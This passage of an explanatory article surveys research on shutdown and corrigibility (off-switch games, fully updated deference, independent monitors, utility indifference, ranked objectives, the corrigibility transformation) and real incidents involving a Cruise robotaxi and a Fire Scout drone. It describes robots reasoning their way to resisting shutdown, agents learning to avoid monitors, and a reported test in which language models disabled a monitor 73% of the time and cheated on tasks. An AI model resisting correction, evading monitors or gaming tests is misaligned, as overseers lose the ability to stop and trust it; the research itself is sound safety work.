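Carey then changes the robot so that it must obey a stop order whenever it is in a state where the stop works. The human can now recommend the safe option and stop any robot that takes the risky one, which yields 0.9 per game on average. The gain disappears if the faulty robot can avoid that state, because it does. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown also works badly. A large reward makes the healthy robots stop as well, so nobody gains anything. A reward that exactly matches the robot's expected loss from stopping works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

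None of this contradicts the proof, which assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct given its evidence. Carey objects that people want a stop button for when something else has gone wrong, and a robot with an error-free prior and reward is unlikely to need one. He would rather have the stop depend on one small, verified piece of code (see the next section).

Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot should test its model of the human before relying on it. The robot would follow orders for a trial period, check how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot's software can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and labels both the same way. The person always chooses the good action, and the robot predicts this perfectly, so it passes the test. It then starts acting on its own and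 always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore stop orders from then on. This is a common-cause fault, since the same confusion affects both the robot's behaviour and the test of its model.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a flawless robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking.

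In their main example, a person wants a program to delete files. The person knows the computer's operating system version, and the program's input includes the kind of code it has. Each combination of version and code is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the program always asks. The person should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average over all four cases is then 1.

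They do better if the program runs legacy code without asking and asks only when it has modern code. The person then knows that a request means modern code and agrees to run it only on version 2.0, which raises the average to 7/4. If the program always asked, the person could not infer from a request which kind of code it had.

Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Telling the person more can, however, make the robot defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the program always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best plan is to ask for only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

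Communication has similarly mixed effects. A robot that can report everything it observes can always defer. But if its vocabulary is limited, adding a single possible message can change the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring. Garber and colleagues constructed these examples to prove that such reversals are possible, and leave open how often they occur in practice.

An operator on a gallery can see the whole aisle, but the scanner of a robot on the floor may detect a person behind a rack whom the operator can't see. If the scanner is working properly, a robot that finishes clearing the spot before stopping may be doing what the operator would want.

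But the players in this game know how reliable each observation is, and a robot with an undetected fault lacks that information. The inspection robot's software treats its wrong position estimate as private information, so it could conclude that the robot is safely in a permitted aisle and that the operator has misjudged the distance from above. A robot that overestimates the reliability of its information will therefore use the argument for acting alone where it doesn't apply.

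### When the robot has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it gets information from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, develops this into a general objection. Suppose a warehouse robot is unsure whether its owner cares most about speed, low energy use or undamaged goods. A plan for the right priority scores 10, a plan for a wrong one scores 0, and a compromise scores 4. Staff working without the robot score 6, because they know the right priority but work less efficiently.

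The robot starts by prioritizing speed, and the staff reach for the off switch. It concludes that speed is the wrong priority and that the other two are equally likely to be right. Because it can't tell which of the two is right, it does best by letting the staff switch it off, which scores 6. Picking one would score 5 on average, and compromising between them would score 4.

Arbital then adds another option, in which the robot avoids being switched off, watches the staff until the right priority is clear, and then pursues it. This option scores close to 10. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything more.

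The robot deferred because it expected the staff to act on the right priority, and if they do, their behaviour reveals that priority. A designer might make the robot believe that watching people won't reveal their priority, but this belief would conflict with its reason for deferring. If nothing could settle which priority is right, the robot would eventually average over the remaining possibilities and pursue that average as a fixed goal.

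Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the article as a reply to Russell's group at Berkeley from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The blog post gives the example of an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Asking people about colours would never lead it to question the paperclips.

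One reply to the objection is that the warehouse robot may be right to stay on. If the owner's real priority is among those it considers, and it learns correctly, it will score 10 where the staff would score 6, so switching it off would be a mistake. Its resistance does harm only if it doesn't consider the real priority or learns the wrong thing from what it sees. On this view, fully updated deference isn't a separate problem from the wrong models that Carey describes.

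This seems correct but doesn't help much, because people want an off switch for exactly those cases. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is meant to make people happy and believes that either an opiate or a stimulant makes them happiest. When people resist the opiate, it switches to the stimulant. It has learned from their reaction, as its designers intended, but it still resists being turned off.

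One can also accept the objection but doubt that it matters soon. A robot with much left to learn about people still has reason to listen to them, and it may be very long before it has learned everything. The argument also applies only to a machine that plans far enough ahead to protect its own future learning. An inspection robot that photographs gauges doesn't plan this way, so overconfidence is a more immediate concern for such machines.

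### Doubt about the goal and doubt about competence

The value U in the off-switch game combines what the person wants with what the action will do. A robot can be sure about one and badly wrong about the other. The inspection robot might give overwhelming weight to not hitting anyone, as its owner wishes, and still drive into the packing area because it is wrong about its own position. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot that knew a person's wishes perfectly could still choose disastrously if it lacked a key fact that the person had.

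*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) includes the distinction in its definition of a "settled" goal. An agent's goal is settled if the agent sees no value in being corrected, either about what the goal is or about errors in pursuing it. For such an agent, the possibility of an override has only disadvantages. An agent that expects oversight to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep that oversight, even if it has no doubt about the goal. Clark notes that researchers disagree about how common settled agents are, and that nobody has tested the part of the definition that concerns competence.

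Fully updated deference is a weaker objection when the robot is uncertain about its own competence than when it is uncertain about a person's goals. Those goals may stay much the same for years, so a robot could eventually learn most of them, but new faults keep developing. In the earlier example, a new fault develops in 2% of missions, so a stop order is as informative in the ten-thousandth mission as in the first. After such an order, even a robot that knew its owner's wishes perfectly would have a 29% chance of being faulty.

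The figure the robot needs is also easier to obtain, because engineers can inspect robots that reported no problem. They have no similar way to confirm that a robot's list of possible human goals is complete.

A robot can still draw the wrong conclusion about its operator from its own log, where all 274 stop orders given after an "all well" report would be recorded as human errors. The more the robot relies on that log, the less weight it will give to the next order.

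Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study deference that a machine learns through repeated interaction. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing. In a simulated grid, the agent's original route crossed lava added after its training. The human knew nothing about the agent's task and corrected the agent by choosing at random among moves that avoided the lava. The two still learned to cooperate. The agent asked near the lava, acted alone elsewhere, and reached its goal without entering the lava.

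Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock, and report fewer safety violations. They prove that if the designers set the rewards and the penalty for asking suitably, any extra independence that benefits the agent can't harm the human.

These results suggest that a supervisor can be useful without being better at the job than the machine. But the agent in the grid learned where to ask, and it had accurate information about its position. If that information were off by a few squares, the agent might ask in a safe place and walk into the lava without asking, leaving the human no way to intervene.

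Soares and colleagues hoped for an agent that understands it may be flawed and lets people correct it, even when it thinks the correction is a mistake. They call building one the hard problem of corrigibility. According to Arbital, this is hard because an ordinary decision-making system that receives evidence it is wrong updates its beliefs and then trusts the result. A corrigible agent would have to expect its conclusions to be wrong even after taking that expectation into account, except for the conclusion that it should shut down.

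Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses, so any choice gives him a reason to change it. Some unusual decision theories can represent this situation, but Arbital leaves open whether any of them would lead an agent to accept shutdown.

Self-doubt may even make a machine less willing to listen. The usual proof that free information is worth having assumes that the agent is certain to update on it correctly. Neth points out that exact updating is often too demanding for real computers, and that an advanced agent would probably realise its own updating might fail. It can then be rational for the agent to refuse free information, because it might handle the information badly and make a worse decision.

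That risk arises when the robot hears the order and then decides what to do about it. Neth distinguishes this from the case in which the person's decision takes effect automatically. The robot then cannot go wrong by updating its beliefs badly in response to the order, and the remaining danger is that the person's signal is mistaken. A robot that doubted its own reasoning would therefore have reason to prefer a stop that bypasses that reasoning, provided the person giving the order is right often enough.

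## Can compliance be made independent of the machine's judgement?

Engineers can use a separate device to stop a machine regardless of its main software's output. Researchers have also tried to give machines preferences that leave them no reason to resist a stop, however sure they are that nothing is wrong. The separate device is enough for a machine that never takes its own stop button into account, but one that plans well enough to keep the device from acting also needs such preferences.

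### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

A hard-wired stop circuit needs someone to press a button. Run-time assurance adds an independent monitor that checks the machine while it works and can stop it regardless of the machine's own judgement. A complex controller does the normal work, but nobody can test it fully. The monitor can switch control to a simple controller that performs only one safe action, such as braking, and that engineers can verify thoroughly.

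Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies it to aircraft whose software is too complex to certify in the usual way. The complex controller can also be a person. In some F-16 fighters, a system pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, for instance because the pilot has passed out.

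The monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over at the next check. If so, the complex controller stays in control, however strangely it behaves, because the monitor doesn't assess whether it has malfunctioned. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose the inspection robot has a monitor that measures the distance to the edge of the packing area from radio beacons on the walls. The monitor checks ten times a second and hands control to the brakes when that distance, D, satisfies

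D ≤ vT + vt + v²/2a + e

T is the time between checks, e is the largest error in the beacon measurement, and the other terms make up the stopping distance from earlier. With a speed of 1.5 m/s, a braking delay of 0.5 s, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a beacon error of up to 0.3 m, the limit is 1.76 m. The monitor always assumes the robot's top speed, because the wheel counter is unreliable on a slippery floor.

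The robot has turned too soon, as before. At one check the beacons put it 1.90 m from the packing area, so the monitor does nothing. A tenth of a second later they put it at 1.75 m, and the monitor applies the brakes. The robot stops about 0.44 m short of the edge, plus or minus the beacon error. The monitor should then keep control. Some Simplex designs return it to the complex controller once the danger has passed, but here the position estimate is still wrong, so the robot would probably set off towards the packers again.

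The operator's stop order can go to the same switch, so that it doesn't depend on the monitor detecting a fault or the navigation software accepting the order.

This safety margin takes up floor space. If a permitted aisle runs within 1.76 m of the packing area, the monitor will stop the robot there every time. At 0.5 m/s that distance falls to 0.66 m, so the designers may prefer to slow the robot rather than widen the gap.

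### What the monitor can miss

A monitor enforces only the limits that somebody gave it. It would catch a robot entering the packing area whether the robot was lost or had learned to cut through. That is an advantage over the failure detectors described earlier, which may treat a learned short cut as normal. But the monitor wouldn't react if the short cut ran through a storeroom that nobody had marked as off limits, or if a packer stepped into the aisle.

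The limits also depend on assumptions about the robot's surroundings. If spilled coolant halves the deceleration, the robot needs 0.56 m more to stop than the monitor allows for, and in the worst case it ends up that far inside the packing area. The designers could assume a wet floor everywhere, but the robot would then make more needless stops.

The simple controller must also have a safe action to take. For a humanoid or a drone, that means balancing or flying, which makes the controller more complex and harder to verify.

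A monitor can also fail because of something it shares with the robot. It might run on the same power supply, take its boundary from the same map, or sit on the same processor and stop when that processor hangs. In the earlier worked example, a second check with the same weaknesses as the robot's self-check left 82 of 100 faults undetected. A monitor that shared nothing with the robot and caught 90% of faults would leave 10 undetected. If 18 of the 100 faults also disabled the monitor, perhaps through a shared map, about 26 would go undetected. (These figures are also invented.) Finding out what the monitor and robot share is therefore more useful than adding more checks of the same kind.

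### A small module for stopping

Some part of the system must work for any stop to succeed, and Carey wants that part to be a small, verified module. He sets three conditions:

- The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the machine's actions.
- The machine has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The machine has some small incentive to keep the module.

All three should hold even if the programmers got the machine's reward, its initial beliefs or its list of possible actions wrong.

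A monitor with its own brakes meets the requirement to override the machine. The other conditions concern what the machine is trying to achieve, and a machine can violate them without anything like a plan to resist. Suppose the inspection robot goes on learning at work and earns a reward for each gauge it photographs. Every stop leaves it less time to take photographs. If the beacons work badly in one corner of the factory, the robot will be stopped less often there, and it may learn to spend more time in that corner, where the monitor still works perfectly but is rarely triggered.

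Some machines' preferences make no difference to whether people can stop them. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on whether they choose to stop it. The same is true of an inspection robot that doesn't learn at work or take its stop button into account when planning. Carey thinks that designs meeting his conditions are feasible for more capable machines, but he doesn't provide one.

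### Compensating a machine for being stopped

A robot that is stopped loses the reward it would have received for carrying on. Suppose the inspection robot expects 10 points for finishing its round and gets 0 if it is stopped, and there is a 20% chance that the operator will stop it. It can take a detour that keeps it out of the operator's sight but reduces its score by 1 point. It would average 8 points by staying in view and 9 by taking the detour, so it takes the detour. If the designers make a stop worth 20 points instead, the robot scores highest by driving alarmingly until the operator stops it. If a stop is worth exactly 10, the robot gains nothing by avoiding or provoking one, and does its round.

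Stuart Armstrong proposed this exact compensation in 2010 under the name utility indifference. Soares and colleagues study a version in which the agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. If nobody presses it, the agent pursues its normal objective U_N. If somebody does, it pursues a shutdown objective U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

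When the stop button is pressed, the correction adds the reward the robot would have expected without the press and subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down, so the robot expects the same total either way. The correction has to change as these expectations change, because a fixed correction of 10 would be too small once the robot found a way to get a reward of 15 by continuing to run.

With this correction, the agent shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button, and it won't sacrifice anything to make a press more or less likely. But until then, it acts exactly as if no one will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues find that this has two bad consequences.

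One problem concerns machines that the agent builds or controls. An agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, could make the machinery halt when someone presses the button. But if this takes even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it, however harshly U_S penalises machinery that keeps running, because the correction exactly offsets any loss under U_S.

The other involves a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10. The agent is designed to value a press the same as no press, so it values the arm at 10 and builds it. An agent that couldn't reach its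 button might do something destructive after every piece of bad news to get people to press the button.

Soares and colleagues suspected that a different way of reasoning about the button might solve the coin-toss problem, but they thought the machinery problem was harder. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later version, Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, that deals with the machinery problem. The agent plans both for the order arriving and for it not arriving, but ignores its own influence on which happens. It therefore prepares to be stopped and makes sure its machines can stop too. However, it has no particular reason to keep the operator properly informed.

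Carey points out another drawback of exact indifference. An agent that is indifferent between stopping and continuing has no defined choice. A designer could let the human break every tie, but the agent would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and it would have little autonomy left.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proves a more general result about an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Trying to prevent a press might lower its chance from 30% to 10%, and trying to cause one might raise it to 90%, but neither changes anything else. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which somebody presses it. The proof needs several conditions that seem harmless, including that the agent has consistent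 preferences and that it cares about the results of tampering but not about the tampering itself.

Two further theorems add to the concern. The first shows that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. The second shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later. A designer who wants to be sure that an agent will leave its button alone must therefore break at least one of the conditions, and on a first look Thornley found none that a useful agent could clearly do without.

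His later remedy is to leave the agent's preferences incomplete. The agent has preferences between runs of equal length but none between a shorter run and a longer one. This lack of preference, called a preferential gap, differs from indifference. If a robot were indifferent between a short run with 5 photographs and a long run with 20, it would prefer the short run as soon as that run offered 6, whereas a robot with a preferential gap would still have no preference.

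The gap keeps the robot useful. If the robot were indifferent between the long run and each of the two short ones, consistency would make it indifferent between taking 5 and 6 photographs in a short run, and it would have no reason to do its job well. With a gap, it can prefer 6 photographs to 5 in a short run and still have no preference about how long it runs.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, with Thornley among them, trained such agents. The agents moved around a small grid, collecting coins, and could press a button that made the game last longer. The training rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently within whatever length the game had, while choosing among the possible lengths at random. The measure of randomness is

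neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible score for both neutrality and efficiency.

An agent that delays its own shutdown half the time could still obey a real stop command. The hope is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs won't give up anything to change that, and blocking a real stop nearly always takes some effort. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, doubts that this is enough. He objects that when such an agent plans for a long run, it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, so it may still prepare to outlast the command.

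### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer can rank the stop above the task instead of balancing the two. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with the weights far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one.

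For example, if the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1 and the value of the task ranges from −10 to 10, an agent that acts without waiting scores −1 instead of +1 on the first objective and so loses 200 points. By acting it could gain at most 120 points on truthfulness, 50 on irreversible effects and 20 on the task, a total of 190. It therefore waits, even if it is certain that the person will make the wrong decision.

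Real agents would learn these objectives imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the chance of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × learning error)

where C depends on how far apart the weights are. If every irreversible step costs at least half a point before weighting, C is 0.32 in the example. With no planning error and a learning error of 0.1 points, the chance is at most about 13%. With an error of 1 point, the formula gives 128%, which guarantees nothing.

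The learning error here is the largest error in any possible situation, not the average. A sign error in the first objective, like the one in Carey's games, would make it 200 points. The bound is therefore useful for small inaccuracies but gives no useful guarantee if the objectives themselves seriously malfunction.

The design could also make a robot very slow. The agent asks for approval whenever it can, which is reasonable for a program about to delete files but not for a robot that adjusts its wheels many times a second. Nayebi notes that the limit on irreversible effects still has to be extended to robots, whose range of movements is continuous.

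Nayebi also considers an agent whose objectives somebody has overwritten, and proves that no program can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever break the rules. One could build an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes, so a general safety checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed that no general method can do this. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, and may be enough for a robot that engineers inspect after every shift.

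### Rewarding the machine as if it had refused

Hudson's method, the corrigibility transformation, starts by giving the agent something that seems unwise, the ability to refuse a stop at no cost. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend anything on disabling the button. The designer then changes what the agent is rewarded for. Each action earns what it would have been worth if the agent had refused all stops, whether or not it does refuse, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them:

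reward = Q(action, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts

Here Q is the agent's own prediction of the long-run value of an action under its original goal.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point for taking a detour to disable the stop signal, and there is a 50% chance of a stop on the direct route. The bonus is 0.1 points.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
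|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse stops | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept stops | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to disable the signal, refuse stops | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to disable the signal, accept stops | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to stop. If the designer only forbade refusal, the agent would take the detour. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and stops when commanded.

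The agent receives the whole reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and doesn't try to maximise later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its future. Hudson proves that the agent does as well as it would have under the original goal until someone requests a stop. The proof requires, among other things, that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation. Disrupting the stop channel must also reduce the agent's reward at least slightly, because otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid it.

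In a simple grid world, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended, while those trained by standard methods almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as expected, because the method changes how an agent responds to being stopped, not what it is trying to do. The test changed only the prompt, so it is weak evidence of what training would do.

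### A supervisor who knows enough to stop it

An agent can accept every stop order and still get its way by making sure that nobody gives one. Carey and Everitt therefore define a property of the agent and its supervisor together, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person orders it to, including in situations where the person would not normally do so.
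- Vigilance: given what the person can observe, they order a shutdown whenever stopping is better on average than continuing, and the agent does nothing to prevent this.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on average, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Together these guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant person orders a stop and the agent obeys. The agent therefore does at least as well as if it had always stopped, and stopping does no harm.

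Carey and Everitt contrast this with an agent that works out for itself when it should shut down. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates a user and ignores instructions, but still ends the conversation exactly when that is best for the user. Unlike an obedient chatbot, it fails the user if they come to care about being obeyed.

Vigilance depends on what the person can observe, so a vigilant person can still miss malfunctions. Suppose a healthy mission is worth 1, a faulty one −10 and a stopped one 0, and 2% of missions are faulty. A supervisor who sees only the robot's own report, which always reads "all well", can expect an average of 0.78 from letting it run. Letting every mission run counts as vigilant, and the average result is positive, but each faulty robot still drives into the packing area. With a separate view that revealed every fault, the supervisor would stop the faulty missions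 and raise the average to 0.98. The guarantee applies to averages, so operators who want to catch individual faults need information that doesn't come from the robot.

The definition is hard to build into an agent. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that satisfies it, but the algorithm requires knowledge of what the person really values. They acknowledge that a designer with that knowledge could simply build an agent to pursue those values. They suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan's merits in front of the supervisor, but leave open how good these approximations are.

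### When the fault is in the part that obeys

The designs that shape preferences remove one kind of dependence on the machine's judgement. In the off-switch game, a robot that thinks it has only a 0.8% chance of being faulty would ignore a stop. With an intact ranking of objectives or an intact corrigibility transformation, it would accept the same stop. The weight on waiting and the bonus for accepting don't depend on how likely the robot thinks a fault is, and an error in its map or position estimate doesn't change them.

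They still depend on the software that recognises the order and stores the preference. The table shows what a fault in either would do.

| Design | The software doesn't recognise the stop order | The stored preference is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor with its own brakes | The monitor stops the robot anyway | The monitor stops the robot anyway, unless the robot has learned to avoid it |
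| Utility indifference | The agent carries on with its normal objective | Too little compensation makes it avoid a stop, too much makes it seek one |
| Incomplete preferences | Nothing in the preferences makes it stop | A preference for longer runs gives it a reason to block the button |
| Ranked objectives | An action already under way continues | A sign error puts acting without approval first |
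| Corrigibility transformation | The agent may try to disable the source of the order | A negative bonus makes it refuse |

Thornley assumes a working link between the button and shutdown, since the agent in his set-up shuts down immediately once somebody presses the button. His remedy, incomplete preferences, gives the agent no reason to tamper with that link, but it was never meant to carry out the stop. A separate circuit can provide the link.

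An agent should accept stops only through designated channels, because otherwise any stranger could halt it. In one of Hudson's grid worlds for the corrigibility transformation, the intended behaviour is therefore to disable an unauthorised source of stop signals and accept the authorised one. If a fault made the agent mistake the operator's signal for a stranger's, the same behaviour would lead it to disable the operator's signal.

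Shutdown instructability isn't in the table because it describes behaviour, not a mechanism. Under its definition, a robot that fails to recognise the order isn't obedient, whatever it prefers. Carey and Everitt explicitly allow for orders that bypass the agent's decision, such as pulling the plug, so a relay that cuts the power can make a robot obedient in their sense. In practice, the two approaches can be combined so that the separate circuit stops the robot and the preferences only have to keep the robot from interfering with the circuit.

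The table also assumes that engineers can locate a stored preference. Objectives shape the training of a large neural network, but the trained network may have no separate part that holds them. A fault or retraining could then affect the robot's skill, its recognition of orders and its tendency to obey them at once.

### Are these designs needed, and what do they cost?

Thorstad argues that the case for shaping preferences is weaker than it looks. He thinks nobody has properly defended the assumptions needed to argue that people would find it hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

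The best-known argument for expecting self-preservation is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on may serve one of them but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. Self-preservation therefore needn't serve all the goals together.

He accepts that Thornley's theorem is valid but thinks it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once it receives a request. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason not to defy them. Such an agent does not meet the condition that it cares only about the results of tampering.

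Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar also argue that many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. If an agent is equally likely to have learned any of them, it will probably favour staying on in an unfamiliar situation, because shutting down is only one option among many. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He says a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never encountered one in training.

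Their defenders have answers, some of which Thorstad sets out himself. Defenders could argue that an agent might badly misunderstand human preferences or hardly care about them, though he wants them to defend this claim in detail. The claim needs less defence when the machine is malfunctioning. The reply that a request changes an agent's beliefs works only if the agent draws the right conclusion from the request, and a robot that overrates its self-check doesn't. The snake example works better for language models than for robots, since the robot-control models described earlier do much worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. Thorstad's criticism may well hold for existential catastrophe, but it is little reassurance about ordinary faults.

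He also objects that some of these designs sacrifice performance for safety. A neutral agent ignores the benefits of running longer. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that always chooses the long run collects 100, while a neutral agent collects about 50 on average, and this gap can grow without limit.

Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues know their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, because it compares an agent only with others that run equally long. They could add that an agent loses usefulness in the ordinary sense only when it can choose how long it runs, so an inspection robot with a fixed round would lose none. But if a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a robot that is neutral about how long it runs might not recharge.

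The objection doesn't apply equally to every design. Hudson proves that the corrigibility transformation doesn't reduce performance before a stop request, and an agent may even perform better because it no longer works to avoid stops. Ranked objectives do reduce performance, mainly because the agent has to wait for approval. An independent monitor takes up floor space and causes some needless stops.

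### The reason Anthropic gives its models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude language models, a document that describes how they should behave and is used in their training. In it, Anthropic asks the models not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even when they are confident that doing so would be right. They may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something they find wrong, but they shouldn't lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction or shutdown.

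Anthropic's reason is that people can't yet verify whether a model's values and judgement are good enough to trust. A model might be confident, and even right, but people don't have the model's evidence. Anthropic wants models that people can reasonably trust on the evidence available to them.

In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it might be wrong. Anthropic, by contrast, explicitly doesn't want a model's acceptance of oversight to depend on doubts about its own judgement, so a model that wrongly considered itself healthy would have the same reason to stop as one that knew it was faulty. Anthropic's request resembles Nayebi's ranking in this respect, although Anthropic explains its reasons to the model instead of fixing numerical weights.

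The model still has to learn this priority in training, and flawed training could distort it along with everything else. Anthropic allows for this by treating good values and acceptance of oversight as safeguards for each other, in case training fails to instil one of them. Neither safeguard would be reliable if the same flaw damaged both.

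## What has happened when machines were told to stop?

Designs for obedient machines mostly deal with how a machine responds to an order, but in real accidents the order often came too late or never came. One aircraft obeyed an order that nobody had meant for it. Few of the machines in these accidents could decide whether to obey, so the evidence on whether machines accept orders comes mainly from tests of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer.

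### A taxi that drove on after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She was severely injured.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

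| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software records a collision from the side |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
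| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

According to Cruise, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A map error contributed, because the map didn't show that the car was already in the outermost lane. Like the inspection robot in the wrong aisle, the car had a wrong model of its situation, but the engineers who investigated found no hardware or software failure.

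The car's sensors had recorded evidence against that model. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The check that finally stopped the car reacted to wheel slip, which didn't depend on the object tracking that had failed. Without it, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 m).

The two movements were a twentieth of a second apart, too close together for a person to intervene between them. The remote staff connected when the car was already pulling over. Even if one of them had understood the situation at five seconds and sent a stop command a second later, the car would already have begun to slow down by itself. The sequence therefore failed at its first steps, because nobody had time to notice and decide.

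Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff to approve any further movement. The car would then have stayed still by default, much as a robot with a heartbeat stops when the messages cease. More cars would block traffic under this rule, and Koopman thinks criticism of earlier blockages may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly. He also thinks a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging.

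The first video that the car sent was also misleading. It lasted 14 seconds and ended before the car moved again, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Staff working from the video drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the accident. Notes from an internal interview suggest that one remote operator had seen the car pulling over, but the investigators never managed to interview that operator.

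Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said its updated software would have kept the car stationary, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing document from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Cruise had ceased business by the time the document was issued. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present the company as favourably as possible, and one of them is heavily redacted.

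### Aircraft out of contact

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds (1.4 tonnes), lost its control link and flew towards Washington. It should have returned to its airfield automatically, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was about 40 miles from the city when it entered restricted airspace.

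The aircraft had detected that its link was down, because its transponder was sending air traffic control the code for lost communications, but it failed to carry out the return. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently arrived just as the return was about to begin, and the software then abandoned it. The Navy said only that a software anomaly let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures.

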